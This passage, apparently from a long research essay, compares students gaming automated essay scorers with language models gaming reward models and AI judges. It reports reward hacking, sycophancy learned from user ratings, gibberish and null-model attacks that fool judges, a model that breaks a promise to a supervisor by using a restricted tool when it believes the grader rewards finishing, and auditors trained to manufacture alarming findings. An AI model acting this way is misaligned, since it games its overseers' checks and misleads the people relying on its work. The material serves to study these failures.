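Length contributed a lot to the high scores. BABEL normally wrote about 500 words, but Perelman made longer essays by generating two from the same keywords and mixing their paragraphs. Fourteen of the 16 top-scoring essays had 950 to 999 words, just under the site's limit of 1,000. Because BABEL raised length, vocabulary and structure together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed, but it does show that meaningless essays with all three could earn the top score.

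BABEL therefore doesn't contradict Bejar and colleagues. They changed one feature slightly in essays that already made sense, while BABEL pushed several features to an extreme. Perelman criticizes their 5 percent limit for this reason. The ETS experiment is closer to what a student with a memorized word list might do in an exam, but BABEL is the better test of whether e-rater's score depends on meaning.

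ETS researchers later built a detector for BABEL essays and, in the process, ran the essays through a 2016 version of e-rater with new features for grammaticality and coherence. By Perelman's reading of their data, it gave only 3s and 4s on two tasks like those in the GRE. But on a writing test for future teachers, about 75 percent of 20,000 BABEL essays got a 5, and so did nearly all of those on a task that asked test takers to compare two sources. These essays were not doubled in length, and Perelman expects that longer ones would have scored higher.

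BABEL also got high scores from the other three essay scorers its creators could access. Short-answer scorers have similar problems, to varying degrees. *Developing an e-rater Advisory* describes a 2014 experiment in which Higgins and Heilman tested three open-source scorers on real answers that they had altered by adding length, words from the question or general academic words. The effect varied greatly between scorers, and the researchers concluded that nobody could predict it from a scorer's design alone. *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer* (Ding, Riordan and colleagues, 2020) also reports a "surprising vulnerability" to artificial nonsense answers.

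### Does gaming take skill?

Defenders of automated scoring can reply that students who know how to exploit these features often write well already. Paul Deane's argument about fluency, as Perelman summarizes it, also covers vocabulary and accuracy. On this view, a student who can fit rare words into long, correct sentences in a 30-minute exam has shown real ability, even if the student did it to raise a machine's score.

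Perelman objects that much of the research behind this argument had elementary and middle school students write for only 12 or 15 minutes, and that later work mostly concerned handwriting and spelling, both of which typing and spell checkers have changed.

The reply is convincing for rare words used correctly. It doesn't apply to the most effective trick of 2001, copying a paragraph, which anyone can do. It also doesn't apply to BABEL, which has no writing ability and puts its rare words in the wrong places. But the participants in 2001 included professors and testing specialists, and Perelman's team had a program do the writing, so neither experiment measured how much a weak student could gain in an exam.

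The ETS researchers who built the detector say that no student is likely to write anything as incoherent as BABEL's text. Perelman agrees that students could never use the generator in a real test, but argues that they can copy its methods by memorizing long words and inflating their sentences. Human readers sometimes notice such tactics. Perelman cites a 1983 report about Brooklyn College, where readers found a batch of placement essays that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph by paragraph.

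### Confidence, agreement and familiar style

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favor answers that sound certain by adding an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct and incorrect answers. They argue that a reward model with knowledge of the subject should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong answer last. All five reward models instead tended to score plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer contained the hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it over wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6 percent.

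In a second test, they labeled answers as "low", "medium" or "high" confidence and recorded which label got the highest reward. A well-calibrated reward model would favor "high" on questions it gets right and "low" on those it gets wrong. The correlation between the favored label and correctness was .35 for the best model and almost zero for DeBERTa. Some of these models therefore rewarded confident wording largely regardless of whether the confidence was justified.

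Flattery is harder to test because it takes many forms. Fein and colleagues studied only agreement. They put a suggested answer into the user's message and checked whether the reward model gave its highest score to the matching answer. For each model, they kept only questions that it answered correctly without a suggestion, so ignorance could not explain agreement with a wrong one.

| Reward model | Agreement when the user was wrong | Agreement when the user was right |
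|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

An ideal model would agree with the user 0% of the time when the user was wrong and 100% of the time when the user was right. DeBERTa agreed about equally often in both cases, so its agreement said almost nothing about whether the user was correct. The AllenAI model almost always agreed with users who were right, but it also agreed with more than half of those who were wrong. A policy trained on its scores would often score higher by repeating a user's mistake than by correcting it. This trick has no direct equivalent for e-rater, whose features do not measure whether an essay agrees with anyone. The closest is reusing the question's wording.

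The same researchers also looked for a bias toward particular language models' writing styles. They measured how predictable each of 4,800 chatbot answers was to one language model compared with nine others. An answer that is unusually predictable to a Llama model, for example, probably reads like Llama's writing. The correlation between reward and this measure averaged only about .1 in absolute value, but it reached .2 to .4 for some pairs of reward model and language model. A style can lower reward as well as raise it. This bias is much weaker than the one toward agreement, but a policy that writes in a favored style would benefit on every prompt.

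There is less evidence here about formatting. Nadaf lists it among the well-documented faults of reward models, and the *reward-lens* software tests for it, along with length, confidence, flattery and repetition.

### Answers with almost no content

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* reviews several attacks in which AI judges gave high scores to even less. Raina and colleagues (2024) and Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that short additions could bring a high score whatever the quality of the answer. In some cases, the word "Solution" or a single colon was enough. Other researchers raised scores with phrases that imitated the structure of reasoning or claimed that most people agreed. "Solution" normally comes before a solution, as "therefore" comes before a conclusion, but a writer can supply either word alone.

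Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested "null models", which give the same answer to every question. The answer was structured gibberish that disrupted the template containing the AI judge's instructions and the texts to compare. These models achieved high win rates on automatic benchmarks.

The null models have no real counterpart in the e-rater experiments. Unlike e-rater, an AI judge receives its instructions and the answer together as text, so the answer can interfere with the instructions. This comes close to tampering with the scorer. Essay graders that are prompted language models have the same weakness in principle, though BABEL could not have exploited it in 2014.

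### Gibberish found by search

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* also reports its own attack on Skywork-Llama-8B, then the top reward model on RewardBench 2. The researchers trained an attacking language model by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's score as the reward. A fixed substitution turned the attacking model's output into text that was not language in any ordinary sense. The researchers tested two kinds of substitution, each on 100 new prompts with eight answers per prompt. They repeated the experiment on a second reward model, Skywork-Qwen-8B.

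| Text scored | Skywork-Llama-8B: mean reward | Share above GPT-5's answer | Skywork-Qwen-8B: mean reward | Share above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | | +8.12 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Gibberish, first substitution | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, second substitution | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

The highest-scoring gibberish beat GPT-5's answers by an average of 26 points on Skywork-Llama-8B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap that large means a person would have about a one in 260 billion chance of preferring GPT-5's answer. The strings were repeated fragments of code, several languages and punctuation. One was a response to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog.

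The random tokens, which serve as the control, got low scores, so the reward model does not reward nonsense in general, and a developer who tested it with random strings would have found nothing wrong. The attacker had to search for nonsense that scored well. Before training, its text under the second substitution averaged −18.15, even lower than the random tokens, and only about 1 percent of its answers beat GPT-5's. The substitution stayed the same throughout, so the rise of 62 points came from training.

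Length mattered here too, but differently than for BABEL. When the researchers cut the first kind of gibberish short, the reward stayed below GPT-5's average at every length they tested up to 1,792 tokens. It then jumped from about +7 to above +30 at the full 2,048 tokens, whereas a reward that simply increased with length would have climbed steadily.

The attack shows that worthless text can earn very high rewards and that a training algorithm can find such text when it is unconstrained. It does not show that ordinary RLHF would end in gibberish, because the researchers switched off the KL penalty, which would normally discourage such a change. If training made each of 2,048 tokens ten times as likely as before, the penalty would be about 4,700β. Even a β of 0.01 would then subtract 47 points of reward, more than the 26 points gained over GPT-5's answers.

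BABEL did not need a search of this kind, because its developers had already built the published features into it. It composes essays at random, without using scores as it writes. A person who reads the list of e-rater's features can see why long words and extra paragraphs should help. The attack on the reward model used no such list and no access to the model's weights. It needed only scores, but a single pass through its 10,000 training prompts, with eight answers each, takes 80,000 of them. A student could learn BABEL's methods from a short description, but the attack produced no rule that a person could follow to write the winning gibberish by hand.

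## What happens when writers work to raise the score

How badly a scorer fails depends partly on optimization pressure, which is how hard a writer or a training process searches for text that scores higher. A student who has taken two practice tests applies very little pressure, far less than the attack that found high-scoring gibberish.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four forms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes. The forms often occur together but have different causes.

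Regressional Goodhart happens because a proxy matches quality imperfectly, so choosing the highest score partly means choosing errors that raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. In a pile of ordinary essays, the one with the highest machine score is probably good, but its score is probably also too high, perhaps because the program missed some of the writer's mistakes. Likewise, a reward model probably scores its top-ranked chatbot answer a little too high.

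In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks quality over the usual range but not beyond it. Longer timed essays tend to be better, but that pattern isn't evidence that 950 words of BABEL's nonsense are any good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) describe the equivalent for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model will keep scoring longer answers higher even where more text no longer helps. The researchers had seen trained policies write very long answers when a short one would have been preferable.

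Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy correlates with the quality but does not cause it. Essays with good arguments often contain rare words, but memorizing a list of rare words improves only the writer's vocabulary. Gao and colleagues again use length as their example. Informative answers tend to be longer, but lengthening an answer does not make it more informative.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone deliberately exploits the proxy, as the 27 people who tried to fool e-rater in 2001 did. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) shows a language model doing something similar on a programming task. The model added unrelated code to its answer because a hidden grading file in its workspace checked for that code.

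### Choosing the best of many

The simplest way to raise a score is to write several texts and keep the highest-scoring one. In the language model version, called best-of-n, the model produces n answers and the developer keeps the one that the scorer rates highest.

Suppose that scores and quality both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and correlate at .71, as in Page's first trial. If we measure both in standard deviations above the average, the expected quality of a text is .71 times its score. The highest-scoring of 10 texts will score 1.54 on average and have an expected quality of 1.09. The highest-scoring of 1,000 will score 3.24 on average and have an expected quality of 2.30. A developer can therefore expect a better text when choosing from 1,000 than from 10, even though the gap between score and quality roughly doubles, from 0.45 to 0.94.

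Gao and colleagues prove a more general version. If quality and the scorer's error are independent and normally distributed, expected quality rises linearly with the score. This kind of regressional Goodhart can therefore make the score too high an estimate of quality, but it can't make expected quality fall as the score rises.

Quality falls only if the scorer makes a different kind of error. A second, hypothetical scorer measures quality perfectly, except for a fault that gives one text in 1,000 the highest possible mark regardless of its quality. The table compares the two scorers.

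| Texts to choose from | Winner's score, correlation .71 | Winner's expected quality, correlation .71 | Winner's expected quality, faulty scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.78 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.30 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.73 | 0.00 |

With 10 texts, there is a 1 percent chance that at least one triggers the fault. With 1,000 texts the chance is 63 percent, and with 10,000 it is almost certain that one will. When a text triggers the fault, the winner is a text of average quality. The faulty scorer is much better than the other scorer when there are few texts to choose from, and a test on 300 ordinary texts would probably not reveal the fault.

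The fault is a crude example of a heavy-tailed error, meaning that very large errors are rare but too common to ignore. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a proxy equal to the goal plus an error. Goodhart's law has only a very weak effect when the error is normally distributed. But if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy values, so a higher score in that range is a sign of lower quality.

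*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether the KL penalty would prevent this in RLHF. Kwa and colleagues show that if the reward model's errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high quality. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model, even with the penalty. When they measured actual reward models, the errors looked light-tailed, which is reassuring, although they warn that future sources of reward may differ. The gibberish attack is consistent with this finding, because enormous errors can be so rare that a model writing ordinary text would almost never come across one.

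But light tails are little protection against a writer who knows what causes an error and can produce it at will instead of waiting for it to happen by chance. If long words triggered the fault in the example, a student who had heard about it could get the top mark on the first try with an essay of any quality. BABEL exploited e-rater's published features in roughly this way.

### Measuring the rise and fall

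Tracking quality throughout training would take a very large number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of the humans. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and they treated its score as the true quality. In each pair of answers, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as better. They used about 90,000 of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

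They applied the pressure in two ways, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The second stage is called overoptimization. These formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

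Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting model. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly overoptimization reduces it. Both are fitted to the data separately for each method. The logarithm is natural. The formula for reinforcement learning probably does not hold very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

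Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on the number of answers:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

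Best-of-n increases $d$ slowly because every answer still comes from the original model. Choosing among 10 answers gives $d = 1.18$, choosing among 1,000 gives 2.43, and choosing among 60,000 gives only 3.16. With the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score would peak at $d = 2.5$, or about 1,400 answers, and would lose its whole gain at about 200 billion answers.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is much better evidence for it than a good fit to data they had already seen.

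Larger reward models withstood more optimization. $\beta$ fell smoothly for both methods as the proxy gained parameters. In the reinforcement learning experiments, $\alpha$ was nearly constant, so a smaller $\beta$ made the peak later and higher. In the made-up example, halving $\beta$ would double both the distance to the peak and the gain there. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

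The larger of the two policies was no better at exploiting the proxy. The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and had less to gain, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. With only two sizes, this is weak evidence about much larger models.

Gao and colleagues link their coefficients to the forms of Goodhart's law. They attribute the difference between the initial slopes of the proxy and gold scores to regressional Goodhart. They attribute most of the later fall in the gold score to extremal Goodhart, which occurs as the policy produces text unlike the reward model's training data. They did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart because they considered their models too weak for it. They warned that the formulas might not hold for models capable of it.

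The other main limitation is that the gold model is also a reward model, with the same kind of architecture as the proxies, so it may share some of their mistakes. A policy that exploited a shared weakness would appear to improve. The experiment also can't detect cases where the people who supply preferences choose answers that only look good. The formulas therefore describe how a proxy departs from the gold model that labeled its training data, and real quality could peak earlier than the gold model's score.

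### Revisions since 2022

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

$$\text{gain in quality} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed for the policy. While $K$ is smaller than $M$, quality rises with the square root of $K$, which matches the early rise that Gao and colleagues found. Once $K$ exceeds $M$, the comparisons do not contain enough information to support further gains, and more optimization risks lowering quality.

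The rule suggests how much optimization a reward model can withstand. Ten times as many comparisons raise $\log M$ by 2.3, so the allowed KL divergence should also rise by about 2.3. For best-of-n, that means choosing among about ten times as many answers.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a formula in which quality rose in proportion to $M$ explained only 57 percent of the variation in peak quality. A formula based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent and one based on $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, so the experiment can't really distinguish between those two. Either way, additional comparisons bring steeply diminishing returns. The pattern held for larger proxies and when simulated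 human inconsistency changed about a third of the labels. But a reward model supplied all the preferences, and the researchers reweighted existing answers to approximate reinforcement learning instead of training a policy.

An October 2026 experiment shows that the problem persists with newer models. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to look for bad behavior in other language models. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, then for identifying a hidden behavior they had planted. It learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it hadn't established. A reward based on comparing two investigations was more robust.

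### GRE essays and a flattering chatbot

These experiments show what can happen when researchers deliberately apply pressure, but it is harder to tell what has happened when real students take a test. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) compared e-rater with human readers by gender, ethnicity and country. On the GRE's issue essay, e-rater scored essays from mainland China an average of 0.60 standard deviations higher than human readers did. That would be 0.6 points on the six-point scale if one standard deviation were a full point.

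The researchers tentatively linked the difference to memorized text. A student can memorize polished general sentences and fit them to almost any question. e-rater would credit their grammar, vocabulary and length, while a human reader might notice that they hardly address the topic. This would be gaming on a large scale, and it fits Pearson's reports of weak test takers who memorize passages.

Another possible explanation is that e-rater missed errors that human readers noticed. Its classroom version tends to miss article errors, and Chinese speakers may make more of these because Chinese has no articles. That would raise e-rater's scores relative to human scores even if no one had memorized anything. If this were the main cause, a similar gap should appear for speakers of other languages without articles.

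Some of the difference could also come from human readers marking down an unfamiliar style of argument or judging second-language writing too harshly. Or the essays may have been longer than others of the same quality, which would raise their e-rater scores whether or not the students had been coached. A difference in averages can't separate these explanations. A better test would compare essays on familiar questions with essays by the same students on questions that no coach could have predicted. If memorized text were the cause, the gap should shrink on the unexpected questions.

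Even if many students memorized text, not all of them meant to fool a machine. Memorizing good sentences is an ordinary way to learn a language, and a student may believe that a prepared introduction is good writing.

OpenAI had a clearer case of a model learning bad behavior from a score. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

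In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. It had been using signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A user may like an answer that agrees with them but regret following it a month later, so a thumbs-up is only a proxy for helpfulness. The diagnosis is OpenAI's own, and nobody outside the company could check it by repeating the training without those signals.

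The cases differ in what people thought of the text. Human readers gave the GRE essays lower scores than the machine did, so comparing the two sets of scores could reveal the problem. GPT-4o was trained partly to increase users' approval, so their quick reactions could not serve as an independent check on it. An experiment with a gold reward model leaves out this kind of error.

### Students and policies under pressure

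A policy makes far more scored attempts than a student, even in a small experiment. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes training a very small language model in runs of 100 updates, each using 16 questions and eight answers per question. Each run produced 12,800 scored answers and was tiny by the standards of AI companies.

A student who gets a 4 does not learn which sentence lost a point, and a reward model also gives a single number for the whole answer. However, the training algorithm can compare several answers to the same question and make the policy more likely to produce the better-scoring ones. To get the same benefit, a student would have to write several essays on one question, have them all scored and work out what the best ones had in common.

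A student can learn a trick from a short description, while in ordinary RLHF a policy has to produce a rewarded feature by chance before training can make it more common. Students can therefore start gaming a scorer after very few attempts if its features are public.

One student's discovery doesn't automatically help anyone else, but a coach can pass it on, and a coaching company that sees hundreds of students' results can learn which advice works. The company is more like a policy than any single student is, in that it combines the results of many attempts and keeps what raises scores. It still learns slowly, and its students may forget or misapply the advice.

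| | Coached student | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scored attempts | A few | Thousands or more |
| Feedback | A score, sometimes with comments or advice | A score for every answer, used to adjust the weights |
| Who learns | The student, and perhaps a coach | The model itself |
| How a trick spreads | Through teaching, word lists and published advice | To every user of the trained model |
| How to undo it | Change the test or the scorer, then wait for coaching to change | Return to an earlier version of the model |

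The developer has the advantage in the last row. OpenAI could begin replacing the flattering version of GPT-4o within three days because it still had an earlier one. ETS can change e-rater, but students will still remember the introductions they memorized.

### Does the writer know?

A coached student usually knows that a scorer exists and roughly what it rewards, but a policy need not know either. Alex Turner, writing as turntrout, argued in 2022 that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it and is not, in general, what a trained model tries to obtain. Praise can similarly strengthen a habit in someone who has never thought about why they are being praised.

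Soubki and colleagues show how a habit can spread in this way. Let $s$ be 1 if an answer has some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which a training update changes the answer's probability. The change in the trait's frequency is then

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where $T$ is the share of answers with the trait and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user. If an update makes those answers 10 percent more likely and the others 10 percent less likely, the covariance is .05, and agreement rises from 50 to 55 percent. The formula does not depend on why those answers did better. It is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection.

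In their experiment, a small language model answered arithmetic questions with four options. The prompt also contained a hint, such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Across training runs, the hints were right between 10 and 90 percent of the time. When they were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the final test. For a model that is bad at arithmetic, a hint that is right half the time is better than a guess among four options. The model became more sycophantic although nobody had rewarded sycophancy itself, and this did not require the model to have any representation of the reward.

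More capable models sometimes seem to think about the grader. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has some representation of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They distinguish this from reward hacking in a summary of the research, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). A model could learn to skip difficult software tests without thinking about rewards. Another could think constantly about the grader and still behave well, because it believes the grader wants good behavior.

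An equivalent test for students would tell one class that the scorer rewards long words and their teacher prefers short ones, and tell another class the reverse. If both classes chose the words the scorer supposedly rewards, they would be writing for the scorer. Højmark and colleagues ran this kind of test on two copies of the same language model. They trained each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what the grader rewards and what some other authority wants, and they reversed the two preferences for the second copy. Telling a model directly what the grader rewards might not work, because the model could recognize the statement as a test.

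They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that did not include safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its programming task. The table shows how often the model broke that promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
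|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader. In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite, so a model following the developer's wishes would have shown the reverse pattern. In some transcripts, the model reasoned about the conflict. The researchers also tested harmless choices of programming style, and again the models' tendency to side with the grader generally grew during training.

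This is good evidence that the late version of o3 used beliefs about its grader to decide what to do in these tests. It does not show that o3 thought about rewards in every task, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The training documents may also have made o3 consider the grader more than it normally would. The effect may not be general, either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Because this was one person's project on a different model, it is stronger evidence against the effect being universal than against the result for o3.

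Whether a policy knows it is gaming the scorer affects how it will respond when the scorer changes. A policy that pads its answers out of habit will keep padding until further training discourages it. A reward-seeking policy could change its behavior as soon as it learned that the new scorer penalizes length, as a coached student would. It might also behave honestly only where it expects the grader to reward honesty, so a good result on an honesty test would be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

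Varied training may make reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards can help on almost any task, while a trick such as padding helps only where long answers score higher. *Physics of RL* reaches this conclusion with a simple mathematical model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking take over even if it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general account of the pressures that make traits spread during training, and tests its equations on real training runs. It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking.

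## Language models writing essays for automated judges

In several experiments since 2024, language models, rather than students, have written essays for automated graders. The grader was e-rater in one experiment, a reward model in another, and sometimes the same language model that wrote the essay.

### A model that grades its own revisions

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan, He and colleagues had a language model revise college application essays for an AI judge, which was the same model with different instructions. They started with 23 personal essays that people had written by 2019, before chatbots could have helped. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 on conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, gave an overall score and suggested improvements. The model acting as author then rewrote the essay, and the judge graded the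 new version. The researchers repeated this for five rounds. The model's weights never changed, so all the optimization pressure came from feedback in the conversation.

The researchers varied how much of the editing history the author and the judge could see, showing each either one or three earlier rounds. With 23 essays in each of the four combinations, they got 92 sequences from GPT-3.5 and 92 from GPT-4. They also hired 23 human raters with a background in the humanities. Three raters graded each essay on the same rubric, and no rater saw two essays from the same sequence.

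With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the revisions much higher than the humans did. The judge's scores rose and then held steady, while the human scores stalled and then fell in the last round. Conventions was the only part of the rubric on which both sets of scores kept rising. GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but less so, and the human scores for its later revisions rose too.

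One of the GPT-3.5 sequences starts with a student's essay about leading a choral speaking team whose members skipped practice. The essay ends with a joke in which the student mentions, as an afterthought, that the team reached the top three. After the first revision, the judge suggested exploring how the experience had shaped the student's leadership. The author reworded the opening paragraph and, after the joke, added two general sentences about building trust and "fostering an environment of motivation and collaboration". The depth score rose from 7 to 9.

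| Version | Depth | Details | Style | Conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| First revision | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Second revision | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Third revision, identical to the second | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The author had met the judge's request in the most generic way and had spoiled the ending. The last row also shows that the scores were noisy, since the same text scored two points lower on details.

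Pan and colleagues had a second copy of the judge score each essay without seeing the editing history. For GPT-3.5, the second copy's scores stayed close to the human scores, so the inflation wasn't simply GPT-3.5's bias toward its own writing. The gap appeared when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant.

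The researchers suspect that a shared history leads the author and judge to misread the rubric in the same way. A simpler explanation, that the judge gives credit when the author follows its advice, doesn't account for why it mattered how much history the author could see, because a judge that can see three rounds sees its own advice either way. The finding is shaky because, with only 23 essays per combination, a real gap could easily fail to reach significance.

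GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old, and the closest experiments on newer models used a different task. In *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026), a model revised stories after feedback, and three annotators compared 40 pairs of first and final drafts without knowing which was which. All three mostly preferred the final drafts. But the rise in the score from the AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with the annotators' choices at only .17 (confidence interval −.15 to .45). The judge's scores may have been a poor guide to which revisions people liked, though 40 pairs are too few to be sure.

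*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found a clearer failure in grade-school mathematics, where answers can be checked. The researchers trained Gemma 3, a Google model, using its own verdicts as the reward. In three of five runs, the judge accepted many more answers after training, with the share rising from 65 percent to 81 percent in one case, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 24 percent. In two of those runs, the wrong answers also became more persuasive to Qwen3-4B, a model from another company, which accepted about 35 percent of them before Gemma's training and more than 60 percent afterward.

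A judge's scores can also rise without better work when developers revise a prompt instead of a model. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production system in which one prompt change raised an AI judge's approval of the system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The new prompt contained vocabulary the judge favored, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects, which was its job.

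### AI-written GRE essays and e-rater

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024), ETS compared its essay scorer, e-rater, with human readers on 2,000 AI-written essays. Ten language models each wrote 100 essays on each of two GRE questions and were told to write about 500 words. E-rater and trained GRE readers scored the essays from 0 to 6. The readers did not know that a machine had written any of them.

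| Model | Readers' average | e-rater's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | +0.65 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | +0.30 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | +0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.42 | 5.00 | +0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | +0.79 |
| Llama 13B (2023) | 1.82 | 4.04 | +2.22 |

e-rater gave all ten models higher average scores than the readers did. For the four models not in the table, the difference was between 0.66 and 0.69. The original Llama stands out because, unlike the others, it had no further training to follow instructions. Readers gave only 1.5 percent of its essays a 4 or better, but e-rater gave 78.5 percent of them at least a 4. These essays come closest to BABEL's, although nobody designed Llama to fool a scorer.

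The researchers compared the essays' features with those of 200 essays people wrote for the same questions in 2021. GPT-4o did much better than the human writers on mechanics and usage, and its words were longer, averaging 5.9 letters compared with 5.1. It was only slightly ahead on grammar and style, and eight of the ten models did worse than the human writers on style. GPT-4o also divided its essays into more parts, with about 12 parts of 44 words each, compared with about 8 parts of 73 words in the human essays. That works out to roughly 520 words per essay for GPT-4o and 600 for the human writers, so GPT-4o did not get its high scores by writing more.

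The development score measures only the average length of an essay's parts, so Zhong and colleagues go too far in taking the human writers' higher score as a sign of strong structure and coherence.

In *AI-assisted Writing*, Hao (2026), one of the ETS researchers, attributes the gap to the essays that e-rater learned from. Among human writers, clean and varied language usually comes with good reasoning, so e-rater gives it a lot of weight. A language model can produce the language without the reasoning, and the same weights then inflate its score. Hao argues that e-rater is not flawed, because its assumptions were sound until AI changed how people write. This is a fair account of the past, but a scorer whose assumptions no longer hold will still give wrong scores.

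The models wrote fluent prose, which e-rater scores too highly, but they were not gaming e-rater in the way BABEL did. None had trained on its scores, and their instructions gave only the question and the length. The gap is better described as causal Goodhart, since polished language doesn't improve an argument. A student who submits such an essay as their own work would be gaming the test, though, because their score would rise without their writing improving.

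People already use language models to write essays outside exams. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) studied real applications using an AI-based measure of essay quality, weighted to match ratings from five admissions officers. Average scores rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, most among international applicants, but the study found a penalty for AI-written essays.

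### Do AI judges prefer their own writing?

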